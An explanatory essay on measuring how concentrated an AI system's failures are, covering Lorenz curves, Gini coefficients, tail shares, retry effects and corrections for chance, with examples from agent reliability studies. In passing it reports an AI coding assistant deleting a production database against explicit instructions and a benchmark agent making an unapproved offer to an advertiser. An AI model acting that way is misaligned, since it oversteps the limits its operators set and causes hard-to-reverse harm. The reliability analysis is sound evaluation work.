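# Measuring how unevenly an AI system's failures fall across inputs, users and tasks

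## Why an average failure rate does not say where failures fall

The usual way to evaluate an AI system is to run it on a collection of inputs, count the outputs that are wrong or harmful, and divide by the number of runs. This gives an average, which does not show which inputs, users or tasks the failures fall on. Measures of concentration show how unevenly the failures are spread across them. Most of these measures come from the study of income inequality, and researchers have since applied them to prediction errors and to algorithms.

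Two systems can each fail on 1% of runs but distribute those failures differently. In the concentrated system, 1% of inputs fail every time and the other 99% never do. In the even system, every input has a 1% chance of failing on each run. If a tester runs both systems on the same 1,000 inputs, 100 times each, an input in the even system has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of never failing, so about 63% of that system's inputs fail at least once.

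| | Concentrated system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 runs | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Inputs that fail at least once | 10 | about 634 |
| Inputs that fail every time | 10 | 0 |
| Most failures on any one input | 100 | usually 5 or 6 |
| Failure rate if every failed run gets one retry | 1% | 0.01% |

With only one run per input, both systems fail on about ten inputs, and no analysis of those results could tell them apart. A second run on every input nearly always can, because the concentrated system fails on the same ten inputs again, while the even system has only about a 10% chance of repeating even one of its first ten failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize accuracy scores for AI agents for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often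 at random.

A failure is an output that a stated test counts as wrong or harmful. Loss is a non-negative number that measures how bad an output is. When outputs are only counted as failures or not, loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A unit is the thing failures are counted over, such as a prompt, a task, a user or a group. The failure probability of an input is the share of repeated runs on that input that fail, and the average failure rate is the mean of those probabilities over all inputs. Concentration is the share of all failures, or of all loss, that falls on a small share of the units. In the concentrated system, 1% of inputs account for all the failures, while in the even system any 1% of inputs account for about 1% of them over enough runs.

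Failures can be concentrated on a few inputs and still be spread evenly across users. Suppose each user sends 100 different inputs, drawn at random from a very large pool. A user of the concentrated system then has the same 63% chance of meeting a failure as a user of the even system. The concentrated system fails a few users on everything they send only if the inputs it handles badly come from those users, for instance because they all write in a language that it handles badly.

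Real agents lie somewhere between the two systems. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, put AI agents through 100 simulated workdays, three times each. The best one, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% every time. If every task had offered the same 68.2% chance, about 97% would have passed at least once and only 32% every time. If each task had either always passed or always failed, both figures would have been 68.2%. In fact the agent failed 16% of the tasks in all three runs and gave mixed results on another 34%. In one of the mixed tasks the agent works as a television programming director and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager agrees. It held back once and made the offer twice. (The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed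 during development, so the failure rate itself is a poor guide to ordinary office work.)

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that, over ten runs, an agent operating a computer succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. Both figures could not occur if every task had the same chance of success. For 36% of tasks to pass all ten runs, each run would need about a 90% chance of success. Almost no task would then fail all ten runs, but about 22% did.

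### Frequency, severity and concentration

Insurers have long separated the frequency of losses from their severity. The Actuarial Community's *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, defines frequency as how often an insured event occurs and severity as the size of each payment; their product is the expected cost. Its running example is a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of local governments. In 2010 the fund had 1,110 policyholders and 1,377 claims, an average of 1.24 claims each. But 707 policyholders made no claims, and one made 239, or 17.4% of the total. A different policyholder made a single claim of about $12.9 million, nearly half of the year's cost.

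Severity can jump while frequency barely changes. In the same fund, claims per policyholder rose from 1.22 in 2009 to 1.24 in 2010, while the average claim rose from $4,572 to $20,452, largely because of that one payment.

Concentration is separate from both frequency and severity. The two systems above have the same frequency of failure and, if every failure does the same amount of harm, the same severity. They differ only in where the failures fall. If every failure became ten times as harmful, severity would rise tenfold, but the failure rate and the concentration would not change.

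Combining the frequency and severity of failures into one score loses information. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation of an agent's safety constraints by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of violations. An agent that commits violations of weight 1.0 on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits violations of weight 0.25 on 4% of tasks. The researchers therefore also report the probability and the average weight separately. They leave safety out of their overall reliability average because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" and think averaging would obscure the worst of them.

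### Which of the two systems is worse

Neither system is clearly better. The developer can repair the concentrated system, which is a large advantage. Once the developer finds the ten bad inputs, it can fix them, block them or send them to a person, and the failure rate drops to zero. The even system has no such set of inputs to find, but retrying helps. If the runs are independent and someone notices the failure, two attempts in a row both fail only once in 10,000 times. Retrying doesn't help the concentrated system, which fails on the same inputs each time. It also doesn't help when actions take effect at once. As Barres and colleagues observe about agents in offices, a deployed agent has one workday to get right, and an offer that has reached a customer is hard to call back.

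Engineers who care about reliability tend to favor the concentrated system. Rabanser and colleagues write that engineers in aviation and nuclear power would rather have failures they can anticipate than a smaller number that surprise them. Their proposed measure of outcome consistency reflects this preference. It is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a task's success rate over repeated runs. The concentrated system scores 1, since a task that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. The even system scores 0.98², or about 0.96. The gap is small because nearly all runs of the same input agree at a 1% failure rate, so consistency is a weak proxy for concentration when failures are rare.

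The reliability argument also depends on somebody knowing where the failures are. Predictable failure is useful to an operator who has a list of the bad inputs, but a user who keeps sending one of them without that list gets a service that never works.

On the fairness view, which concerns that user's position, the even system looks better because nobody faces more than a 1% chance of failure on any request. Economists and risk analysts studied the same problem decades ago, with deaths in place of failed runs. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, gives an example from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In one group of ten people, two face a 0.10 risk of death; in another group of ten, four face a 0.05 risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both. A policy maker who only wants to minimize deaths has no reason to prioritize either group, while one who cares about equity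 would start with the two people at higher risk.

Some regulators have taken the second position. In Linnerooth's account, the UK's National Radiation Protection Board argued for placing a higher value on preventing the same total amount of radiation exposure when each exposed person receives a larger dose. Linnerooth reads this as implicitly rejecting "deaths averted" as the goal of policy. Spending a fixed budget this way may save fewer lives overall, which is the worry behind the paper's title.

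Making risks more equal can also make the total number of deaths less certain. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so there will be exactly one death. Now give each of them an independent 50% risk instead. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that anyone whose preferences over the number of deaths favor equity in this sense must also be willing to gamble on that number, which conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person among *N* with an independent risk of 1/*N* for each. The results suggested that most people put avoiding a catastrophe ahead of equity, at least for choices of this kind.

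In one pass through 1,000 inputs, the concentrated AI system fails exactly ten times. The even system fails ten times on average, but in about three passes out of a thousand it fails 20 times or more. This difference hardly matters for minor mistakes, but it could matter if many failures at once would overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

Some philosophers reject the fairness argument. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal disputes the common assumption that fairness applies to the distribution of risks at all. On that view, giving people equal chances of failure is not in itself fairer than giving them unequal chances.

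These differences don't make either system better in general. The system with concentrated failures is probably a better starting point for a developer who can find the inputs it fails on, but worse for the people who send those inputs before it is fixed. How much a person should trust either system also depends on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

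### Catastrophic tail failures

The discussion so far has treated all failures as equally severe. A catastrophic tail failure is a rare failure so severe that good average performance does not make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case that comes close to this for the business involved, in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

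Such failures are hard to see in an average. If each ordinary failure has a loss of 1, both example systems have an average loss of 0.01 per run. Adding a new kind of failure that happens once in a million runs and has a loss of 100,000 would raise the average failure rate only from 1% to 1.0001%, but it would raise the average loss from 0.01 to 0.11. The new failure would do ten times as much damage as all the ordinary ones together, yet a test of 100,000 runs would miss it about nine times in ten.

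This raises two questions. Does concentration among the ordinary failures that testers can observe predict the catastrophic ones that they mostly cannot? And do average safety scores hide a dangerous concentration of failures in the systems that people actually use? Both questions require inferring from the evaluation set (the inputs tested before release) to deployment, where the system receives far more inputs.

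The place with the most failures can be different from the place with the worst failure. In the Wisconsin fund, the policyholder with 239 claims was not the one with the $12.9 million claim. A year of insurance claims doesn't settle whether the same is true of AI systems. There is some reason to expect frequent and severe failures to occur together in an AI system, since an input that it handles badly may produce both its small mistakes and its large ones.

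### Where the measures come from

In 1905 Max Otto Lorenz proposed a curve to show how unequally wealth is distributed. It plots the share of all wealth held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. Pellegrino (2024) recounts in *The Gini coefficient* that Lorenz used such curves to show that incomes in Prussia were more concentrated in 1901 than in 1892.

In his 1912 book *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, the Italian statistician Corrado Gini studied the average gap between all pairs of values in a set. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, count 13 formulations of the index in the book. Gini's 1914 paper introduced the concentration ratio, which is 0 when all units have equal amounts and 1 when a single unit has everything. The formula in use today, with its exact link to Lorenz's curve, comes from Gaetano Pietra's work in 1915.

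Gini meant the ratio to apply to more than money. His 1914 paper, whose English translation Giorgi (2005) introduced in *Reasons for a translation*, compares concentration across very different quantities. It gives 5.88% for the heart rates of 263 Native American men and about 69% for private landholdings in the Australian state of Victoria. The average gap between pairs of values was used on errors before it was used on wealth. Pellegrino notes that German-language astronomers worked with it from 1869 onward in the theory of observational errors. Gini claimed to have learned of their work only when his 1912 book was practically finished.

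More recently, Pernot and Savin (2021) applied the Gini coefficient to prediction errors in *Using the Gini coefficient to characterize the shape of computational chemistry error distributions*, because two sets of errors can have the same average size but very different risks of a large error. They found the coefficient a useful supplement to the average, but ambiguous on its own except at extreme values. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) applied inequality indices to the benefits that people receive from an algorithm's decisions. These indices split total inequality into parts between and within groups, so an auditor can see how much unevenness a comparison of group averages would miss.

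## How the Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and tail shares are calculated

Suppose ten people use the same AI system equally often for a month. Five encounter no failures, and the other five encounter 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. The average is 2 failures per user, but one person encounters more than half of the 20 failures. The Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and the tail share all summarize this unevenness, and each calculation starts by sorting the users from fewest failures to most.

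| User | Failures | Share of users so far | Share of failures so far | Weight in the Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 each | 50% | 0% | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 90% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 100% | 100% | 0.9 |

The Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of failures against the cumulative share of users. Here it stays at zero for the first half of the users, who have no failures. It then climbs to only 40% of the failures at 90% of the users, and rises steeply to 100% with the last user. If all ten users had two failures each, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

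Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, recommend joining the points with straight lines instead of steps. The order of users with equal counts then doesn't matter, and the curve cannot cross the diagonal. Under their method for units with unequal exposure, the horizontal axis shows the share of total exposure, and the units are sorted by failures per unit of exposure.

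### Calculating the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under the diagonal is 0.5. The area under the example's curve can be split into ten strips, each 0.1 wide, and each strip's area is its width times the average height of its two edges. The strips' areas add up to 0.125, so the area between the diagonal and the curve is 0.375 and the Gini coefficient is 0.75.

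A different formula gives the same number without any curve. It compares every user with every user:

G = (mean absolute difference) / (2μ)

where μ is the mean. The user with 12 failures differs from the other nine users by 100 in total, and the remaining pairs add another 50. Counting each pair in both directions gives 300, and there are 100 ordered pairs if each user also pairs with themselves, so the mean absolute difference is 3. Twice the mean is 4, and 3/4 is 0.75. In words, the Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two randomly chosen users, expressed as a multiple of the mean.

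The third formula uses the quantile function Q(p), which is the loss of the unit at position p in the sorted list, with p running from 0 to 1. In the example, Q(p) is 0 for p below 0.5 and 12 for p above 0.9. The formula is

G = ∫ (2p − 1) Q(p) dp / μ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. It follows from the area definition in a few steps. The height of the Lorenz curve at u is L(u) = ∫ Q(p) dp / μ, with the integral running from 0 to u. A unit at position p adds to the height of the curve everywhere to its right, which is a stretch of length 1 − p, so the area under the curve is ∫ (1 − p) Q(p) dp / μ. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area. Since ∫ Q(p) dp / μ equals 1, the difference simplifies to the formula above. Hallin and Mordant (2022), in *Center-Outward Multiple-Output Lorenz Curves and Gini Indices*, list the area and pairwise forms alongside a covariance form, 2Cov(X,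 F(X))/μ, which is this same integral in other notation.

The factor 2p − 1 is a weight, and the last column of the table gives its average for each user. Multiplying each user's failures by that average and adding the results gives 15. Dividing by the ten users and by the mean of 2 gives 0.75 again. *Interval estimators for inequality measures using grouped data* (2019) gives a version for spreadsheets that uses ranks in place of these weights: 2Σi·xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n, where xᵢ is the i-th smallest value. In the example, the ranks times the failures add up to 185, which gives 370/200 − 1.1, or 0.75.

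The weights depend only on a user's rank. Moving one failure from the user with 2 to the user with 4 raises the Gini coefficient from 0.75 to 0.76, and so does moving one from the user with 4 to the user with 12. The coefficient therefore rises no more when a failure shifts to the worst-affected user than when one shifts between neighbouring ranks lower down, which is a drawback for anyone mainly concerned with the very worst cases.

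Economists use two versions of the pairwise formula. One divides the sum of the differences by n², as above, and the other by n(n − 1), which leaves out the pairing of each unit with itself. For the ten users, the first gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.83. Ray (2021), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”*, discusses a textbook example in which one of two people has all the income. Dividing by n² gives 0.5, while dividing by n(n − 1) gives 1. The case for n(n − 1) is that an index should reach its maximum when a group is as unequal as it can be. Ray prefers n² because the result then stays the same if every person in the population is copied. With n(n − 1), the index is 1 whenever one person has everything, whether the group has two people or a million.

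Ray's argument seems right for AI evaluation. Duplicating every prompt in a test set adds no information, and it leaves the n² version unchanged. Duplicating the ten users, however, would lower the n(n − 1) version from 0.83 to 0.79. The drawback of the n² version is that it cannot reach 1 for small groups. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (2015) shows that its maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten users. With thousands of prompts, the two versions are practically identical.

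### Tail shares and the tail average

The worst 10% of the users in the example are one person, who has 12 of the 20 failures, so the worst-10% share is 60%. This equals 1 minus the height of the Lorenz curve at 90%. A tail share therefore uses one point of the curve, as *Extremal points of Lorenz curves and applications to inequality analysis* (2021) observes about the top-1% income shares in the news. Failures could move around among the other nine users without changing the worst-10% share. With ten users, the worst 5% is half a person. Drawing straight lines between the curve's points assigns half of the worst user's failures to each half of that user, so the worst-5% share is 30%.

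The tail average is the mean loss among the worst units. Financial economists call it expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). According to *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), it has replaced a simple quantile as the official measure for setting banks' minimum capital. If α is the share of units below the cut-off, so that the worst units make up a share 1 − α, the definition is

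tail average = ∫ Q(p) dp / (1 − α)

with the integral running from α to 1. For the worst 10% of the example's users, α is 0.9 and the tail average is 12.

*Estimation of Quantile Functionals in Linear Model* (2024) writes both the tail average and the Lorenz curve with the quantile function, which makes the link between them easy to see. The share of the worst 1 − α is 1 − L(α), or ∫ Q(p) dp / μ with the integral running from α to 1. The same integral appears in the tail average, so

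share of the worst (1 − α) = (1 − α) × tail average / mean

In the example this is 0.1 × 12 / 2, or 60%.

This formula shows how a tail share and a tail average can give different impressions of the same system. If every user met twice as many failures, the tail average would double to 24 and the share would still be 60%. If the developer instead removed all the failures of the three users who had 1, 1 and 2, the tail average would stay at 12 because it excludes the other users' failures. But the total would fall to 16, and the worst user's share would rise to 75%. A rising share can therefore mean that the system improved only for users outside the tail.

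When the cut-off for a tail average falls inside a block of equal losses, only part of that block should count towards the average. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives an example in which the two largest losses, 900 and 1,000, fill only two fifths of the worst 5%. Losses of 800 fill the other three fifths, so the tail average is 3/5 × 800 + 2/5 × 950, or 860. Many textbooks define the tail average as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. This gives the same result for continuous losses but can be badly wrong for pass/fail results. If 2% of inputs fail, the 95% quantile of the loss is 0. Every input has a loss of at least 0, so the textbook definition gives the overall mean of 0.02. The correct tail average for the worst 5% is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, because failures make up two fifths of that group. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* gives a general formula with a correction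 term for such ties.

### One pass/fail run per input

Many evaluations run each prompt once and record a pass or a failure. If a share f of the inputs fail, the Lorenz curve is flat until it has passed all the inputs that succeeded, and then rises in a straight line to the corner. The area under it is a triangle of size f/2. Twice that, subtracted from 1, leaves

G = 1 − f

The Gini coefficient then equals the pass rate. A system that fails on 1% of inputs gets 0.99 and one that fails on 10% gets 0.90, regardless of which inputs would fail if the test were repeated.

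After a single run on 1,000 inputs, the concentrated and even systems described earlier both have a Gini coefficient of about 0.99. But when it is calculated from their true failure probabilities, the coefficient is 0.99 for the concentrated system and 0 for the even one. Chance keeps the even system's measured coefficient above 0 for any practical number of runs.

If failures are rare, running each input a few more times does not remove the problem. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* includes the well-known result that the Gini coefficient is never smaller than the share of zeros in the data. If 95% of inputs show no failures in three runs, the coefficient is at least 0.95, and most of that may only reflect how rare failures are. Tail shares need the same caution, because when each input is run once and fewer than 5% fail, the worst 5% of inputs always account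 for 100% of the failures.

### A ceiling that rises as systems improve

Unlike income, an input's failure probability has an upper limit of 100%. For a given average failure rate μ, failures are therefore most uneven when a share μ of the inputs always fail and the rest never do. This pattern has the same Lorenz curve as a single pass/fail run with failure rate μ, so the Gini coefficient of failure probabilities cannot exceed 1 − μ.

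The Gini coefficient can be at most 0.60 for a system that fails 40% of the time and 0.99 for one that fails 1% of the time. An improved model can therefore have a higher coefficient than its predecessor without being worse on any input. Suppose a model always fails on 40% of inputs and never on the others, and its developer fixes the failures on half of those inputs. The coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the developer had instead halved the failure probability on every input, the coefficient would have stayed the same, because multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change the Lorenz curve.

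Health economists have argued about this for years, because many of their variables, such as whether a person has a disease, also have an upper limit. They mostly use the concentration index, a relative of the Gini coefficient that sorts people by income instead of by health. *Decomposing socio-economic inequality in catastrophic out-of-pocket health expenditures in Malawi* cites a result by Adam Wagstaff that this index must lie between μ − 1 and 1 − μ for a bounded variable in a large sample. In *When the technical is also normative*, Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022) reviewed studies from 2015 to 2017 that used such indices and found 40 that applied them to bounded health measures. Only half acknowledged that the index's possible range might vary, and two reported their results relative to that range.

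One remedy is to divide the index by its maximum possible value, 1 − μ. *Income inequality in uptake of voluntary versus organised breast cancer screening* describes this correction, which is due to Wagstaff. Applied to the Gini coefficient of failure probabilities, it gives 1 whenever some inputs always fail and the rest never do, so repairing half of the failing inputs no longer raises the measured concentration. *Inequality measurement for bounded variables* argues for the same general approach, measuring inequality as a share of the maximum attainable.

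The corrected coefficient can change even when each input's share of the failures does not. A model with an average failure rate of 40% and a Gini coefficient of 0.30 has a corrected value of 0.50. If every failure probability halves, the coefficient is still 0.30, but its ceiling rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so the corrected value drops to about 0.38. Concentration is unchanged if it means the share of failures that falls on the worst inputs, but it has fallen if it means how close the system is to always failing on a fixed set of inputs and never on the rest. When comparing models with very different failure rates, it is probably safer to report the uncorrected coefficient and the average failure rate together than to rely on a single corrected number.

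### Measuring errors or measuring accuracy

A developer can describe the same results by each user's failure rate or success rate. The average failure rate determines the average success rate, but the Gini coefficient for failures can be very different from the one for successes.

Suppose 10% of users get 90% accuracy and the rest get 100%. The mean accuracy is 99% and the mean error is 1%. The gap between any two users is the same size on both scales, so the mean absolute difference is 0.018 on both. On accuracy, the Gini coefficient is 0.018/(2 × 0.99), or about 0.009, which looks like almost perfect equality. On errors, it is 0.018/(2 × 0.01), or 0.90, because a tenth of the users have all the errors. In general,

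Gini of errors = Gini of accuracy × mean accuracy / mean error

The difference between the two coefficients grows as the system becomes more accurate. They are equal when mean accuracy is 50%, and at 99% one is 99 times the other.

The ranking of two systems can also reverse depending on whether accuracy or errors are measured. Suppose a weaker system gives half its users 60% accuracy and the other half 80%, while a stronger one gives half its users 98% and the other half 100%. The weaker system has the higher Gini coefficient for accuracy, but the stronger one has the higher Gini coefficient for errors, because half of its users have all the errors. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, describes the classical inequality measures as one-sided for this reason and derives alternatives that give the same result for errors and accuracy.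 For values between 0 and 1, the Gini-based alternative equals 4μ times the Gini coefficient. Wagstaff's correction also gives the same result for both.

| | Weaker system (60% or 80%) | Stronger system (98% or 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of accuracy | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Gini of errors | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Wagstaff's index, on either side | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Erreygers's index, on either side | 0.20 | 0.02 |

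Each of the two alternative indices ranks the systems the same way whether it is calculated from errors or from accuracy, but the two indices give opposite rankings. Erreygers's index depends on the absolute gap, which is 20 percentage points in the weaker system and 2 in the stronger one. Wagstaff's depends on how close each system is to the most unequal distribution possible at its overall error rate. Contoyannis and colleagues conclude that choosing between such indices is partly a value judgment about what counts as inequality, even when the choice looks technical.

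Errors are the natural quantity to use when measuring how concentrated failures are, but researchers often use accuracy instead. *FedGA* (Liu, 2025), for instance, computes the Gini coefficient of users' accuracies to train a fairer shared model. A coefficient computed this way can help compare methods of similar accuracy, but a value near zero does not mean that errors are evenly spread.

### A use in training language models

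*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) illustrates several of these issues. It proposes multi-moment policy optimization (MMPO), a method for training language models on mathematics problems. Standard trial-and-error training, including the widely used method GRPO, is designed to lower the average failure probability.

MMPO minimizes the average of F + F² + F³ + F⁴ across problems, where F is the model's probability of failing a problem. Adding 1 to this sum gives the expected number of attempts until the first success, counted as five if the first four attempts fail. A model that fails half the time on every problem scores about 0.94. A model that always fails on half of the problems and always solves the rest scores 2, because each problem it fails contributes 4. The researchers prove that, among models with the same average failure probability, the objective is always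 lower for the one whose failures are spread more evenly.

One study compared two training methods, MMPO and GRPO, using two small models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models were trained on 7,500 problems and tested on five sets of competition problems. To measure evenness, the study sampled 16 answers to each test problem and computed the Gini coefficient of the success rates. It left out problems on which both methods had success rates below a threshold or both had rates close to 100%, and repeated the comparison for several thresholds. MMPO had a lower coefficient than GRPO at every threshold, so its success rates were more even.

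This supports the claim that MMPO spreads its successes more evenly over problems of middling difficulty, but it is weaker evidence about failures. Zhang and colleagues divided each method's success rates by their mean to separate evenness from average accuracy, but this rescaling does not change the Gini coefficient. MMPO was also more accurate, averaging 47.6% on the larger model compared with GRPO's 45.0%, and higher success rates tend to lower a Gini coefficient of success by themselves. If those averages also held for the problems in the comparison, MMPO's coefficient would have to be at least about 10% lower than GRPO's for its failures to be more even too. The filter also removes the problems that both methods nearly always fail, where failures are most concentrated.

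The published averages, with each of the five sets weighted equally, allow a rough check of how failures are distributed. After 16 attempts, the larger model had still not solved 37.8% of problems when trained with GRPO, and 33.8% when trained with MMPO. Both figures exceed a third, so the model failed every attempt at the worst third of problems under either method. That third accounted for about 61% of all failures under GRPO and about 64% under MMPO. MMPO's failures were slightly more concentrated by this measure, but only because the model failed less often on the other two thirds. A developer would be right to prefer MMPO here despite its higher tail share.

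### Lorenz curves that cross

If one system's Lorenz curve lies entirely below another's, its losses are more concentrated by any of the usual measures. If the curves cross, this comparison doesn't rank the two systems, and different measures can disagree, as Contoyannis and colleagues also point out for their health indices. Ray describes the Gini coefficient as one of many ways to extend the ranking to such pairs.

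Two systems can have the same average failure rate and the same Gini coefficient but different patterns of failure. For example, system A might fail on 50% of runs for 1% of its inputs, perhaps those in a rare language, and on 1% of runs for the rest. System B might fail on 2.46% of runs for half of its inputs and on 0.52% for the other half.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1.49% | 1.49% |
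| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of failures on the worst 1% of inputs | 34% | 1.7% |
| Share on the worst 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Share on the worst half | 66% | 83% |
| Average failure rate among the worst 5% | 10.8% | 2.46% |
| Failure rate if every failed run gets one retry | 0.26% | 0.03% |

For two groups like these, the Gini coefficient is the worse group's share of the failures minus its share of the inputs. That gives 0.336 − 0.01 for system A and 0.826 − 0.5 for system B, both about 0.33. The Lorenz curves cross where the worst 34% of inputs have 55% of the failures. The worst inputs account for a larger share of failures in system A below that point and in system B above it.

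The two systems are very different for most safety purposes, but neither the average failure rate nor the Gini coefficient shows this. A user who only sends inputs from system A's bad group gets a failure half the time, while no user of system B faces more than a 2.46% chance of failure on any request. Retrying helps far more with system B. Only system A has a small group of inputs to repair, and repairing it would bring the system's failure rate down to about 1%.

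Vitalik Buterin (2021), in *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient*, makes the same complaint about measuring wealth. He imagines one society where half the people share everything equally and the other half have nothing, and another where one person owns half of everything and the others share the rest equally. Both have a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, but the problem is poverty in the first and concentrated power in the second. Buterin recommends measuring the two problems separately, and for concentration suggests the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. Squaring makes the index much more sensitive to the largest shares than the Gini coefficient is. For the ten users at the start of this section, the index is 0.415, and the worst user contributes 0.36 of that.

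A simpler remedy for AI evaluations is to report the tail shares for a few cut-offs next to the Gini coefficient and the average failure rate. In the example, the worst-1% share alone distinguishes the systems. But the cut-off matters. If system A's bad group were one input in 10,000, it would barely change the worst-5% share, even if the system failed on it every time.

### Other measures called Gini

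Machine learning also uses the name "Gini" for two other quantities, so a reader who sees a "Gini of 0.9" has to check which of the three it refers to.

The Gini score in credit scoring and insurance measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, and a higher score means a better ranking. As Brauer and Wüthrich explain, it is a ratio of two areas. The first lies between the diagonal and the curve produced by sorting cases by the model's predictions, and it is divided by the area between the diagonal and the real Lorenz curve. For yes/no outcomes, the score is equivalent to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, and the usual conversion is 2 × AUC − 1. If a monitoring tool perfectly ranks the ten users by how many failures they will meet, its Gini score is 1, although the Gini coefficient of the failures is still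 0.75. If it puts the user with 4 failures ahead of the user with 12 and gets the rest right, its score is about 0.89.

Gini impurity, which decision trees use to choose how to split the data, is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the same branch belong to different classes. For passes and failures with failure rate f, it equals 2f(1 − f), which is also the mean absolute difference between two runs. Dividing that difference by 2f gives the Gini coefficient, 1 − f. With a failure rate of 1%, the impurity is about 0.02 and the Gini coefficient is 0.99.

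## Telling real concentration from chance

Rare failures look concentrated even when every unit has the same risk. The even system fails on 1% of runs whatever the input. Suppose a tester runs it ten times on each of 1,000 inputs. This gives about 100 failures, so about 904 inputs have none, and most of the others have exactly one. The Gini coefficient of these counts is about 0.91, although the coefficient of the underlying failure probabilities is 0.

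To interpret a measured coefficient, a tester therefore has to know what chance alone would produce. If failures are rare and independent, the number per unit follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the mean number of failures per unit, λ. Its Gini coefficient follows from the pairwise definition. The gap between two units' counts equals the number of thresholds (0, 1, 2 and so on) that one count exceeds and the other does not. If F(k) is the share of units with at most k failures, threshold k separates two random units with probability 2F(k)[1 − F(k)]. Adding these probabilities gives the mean absolute difference, and dividing by 2λ gives

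G = Σ F(k)[1 − F(k)] / λ

For λ = 0.1 the first three terms of the sum are 0.0861, 0.0047 and 0.0002, so G is 0.091/0.1, or 0.91. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, give the same result in closed form:

G = e^(−2λ) [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most spreadsheets can calculate. For small λ the result is close to 1 − λ, much like the rule G = 1 − f for a single pass/fail run. For large λ it is close to 1/√(πλ).

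| Mean failures per unit (λ) | Runs per input for the even system | Units with no failures | Gini coefficient | Generalized Gini | Worst-5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 | almost none | 0.18 | 0.18 | 9% |

With equal risks, the true Gini coefficient is 0 and the true worst-5% share is 5%, so any excess over those values in the table is due to chance. The excess shrinks slowly as runs are added, and a tester would need about 127 failures per input, or about 12,700 runs of each input, to get the even system's measured Gini coefficient below 0.05.

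### A correction from criminology

Criminologists had the same problem when they counted crimes at individual addresses or on short stretches of street, because many of their data sets had more places than crimes. Sherman and colleagues found that all 4,166 robbery calls in Minneapolis came from 2.2% of the city's places. But even if every call had come from a different place, the calls would have covered only 3.6% of places.

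Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, proposed comparing the Lorenz curve with the most even distribution possible for the number of crimes. If c crimes fall on n places and c is smaller than n, the most even outcome is one crime each at c places and none elsewhere. The area under that Lorenz curve is c/(2n), while the area under the observed curve is (1 − G)/2. The generalized Gini coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the observed area to the largest possible one, which gives

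G′ = max(n/c, 1) × (G − 1) + 1

When there are at least as many crimes as places, G′ equals G.

Bernasco and Steenbeek applied the formula to 14,375 street segments in The Hague. The ordinary coefficient was 0.86 for 7,135 assaults and 0.73 for 37,121 break-ins, so assaults looked more concentrated. The generalized coefficient was 0.72 for assaults and still 0.73 for break-ins.

When risks are equal, the correction removes most of the effect of chance at λ = 0.1 but none of it at λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, n/c is 10, so G′ is 10 × (0.909 − 1) + 1, or about 0.09. With λ = 1, the multiplier is 1, so the coefficient stays at 0.52 although the true value is 0. The formula allows for crimes being indivisible between places, but not for random clustering. In The Hague, equal risks on every street would have given a generalized coefficient of about 0.35 for assaults and 0.34 for break-ins. Because these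 values are nearly the same, the two crimes can still be compared, but neither crime's coefficient measures the concentration of risk.

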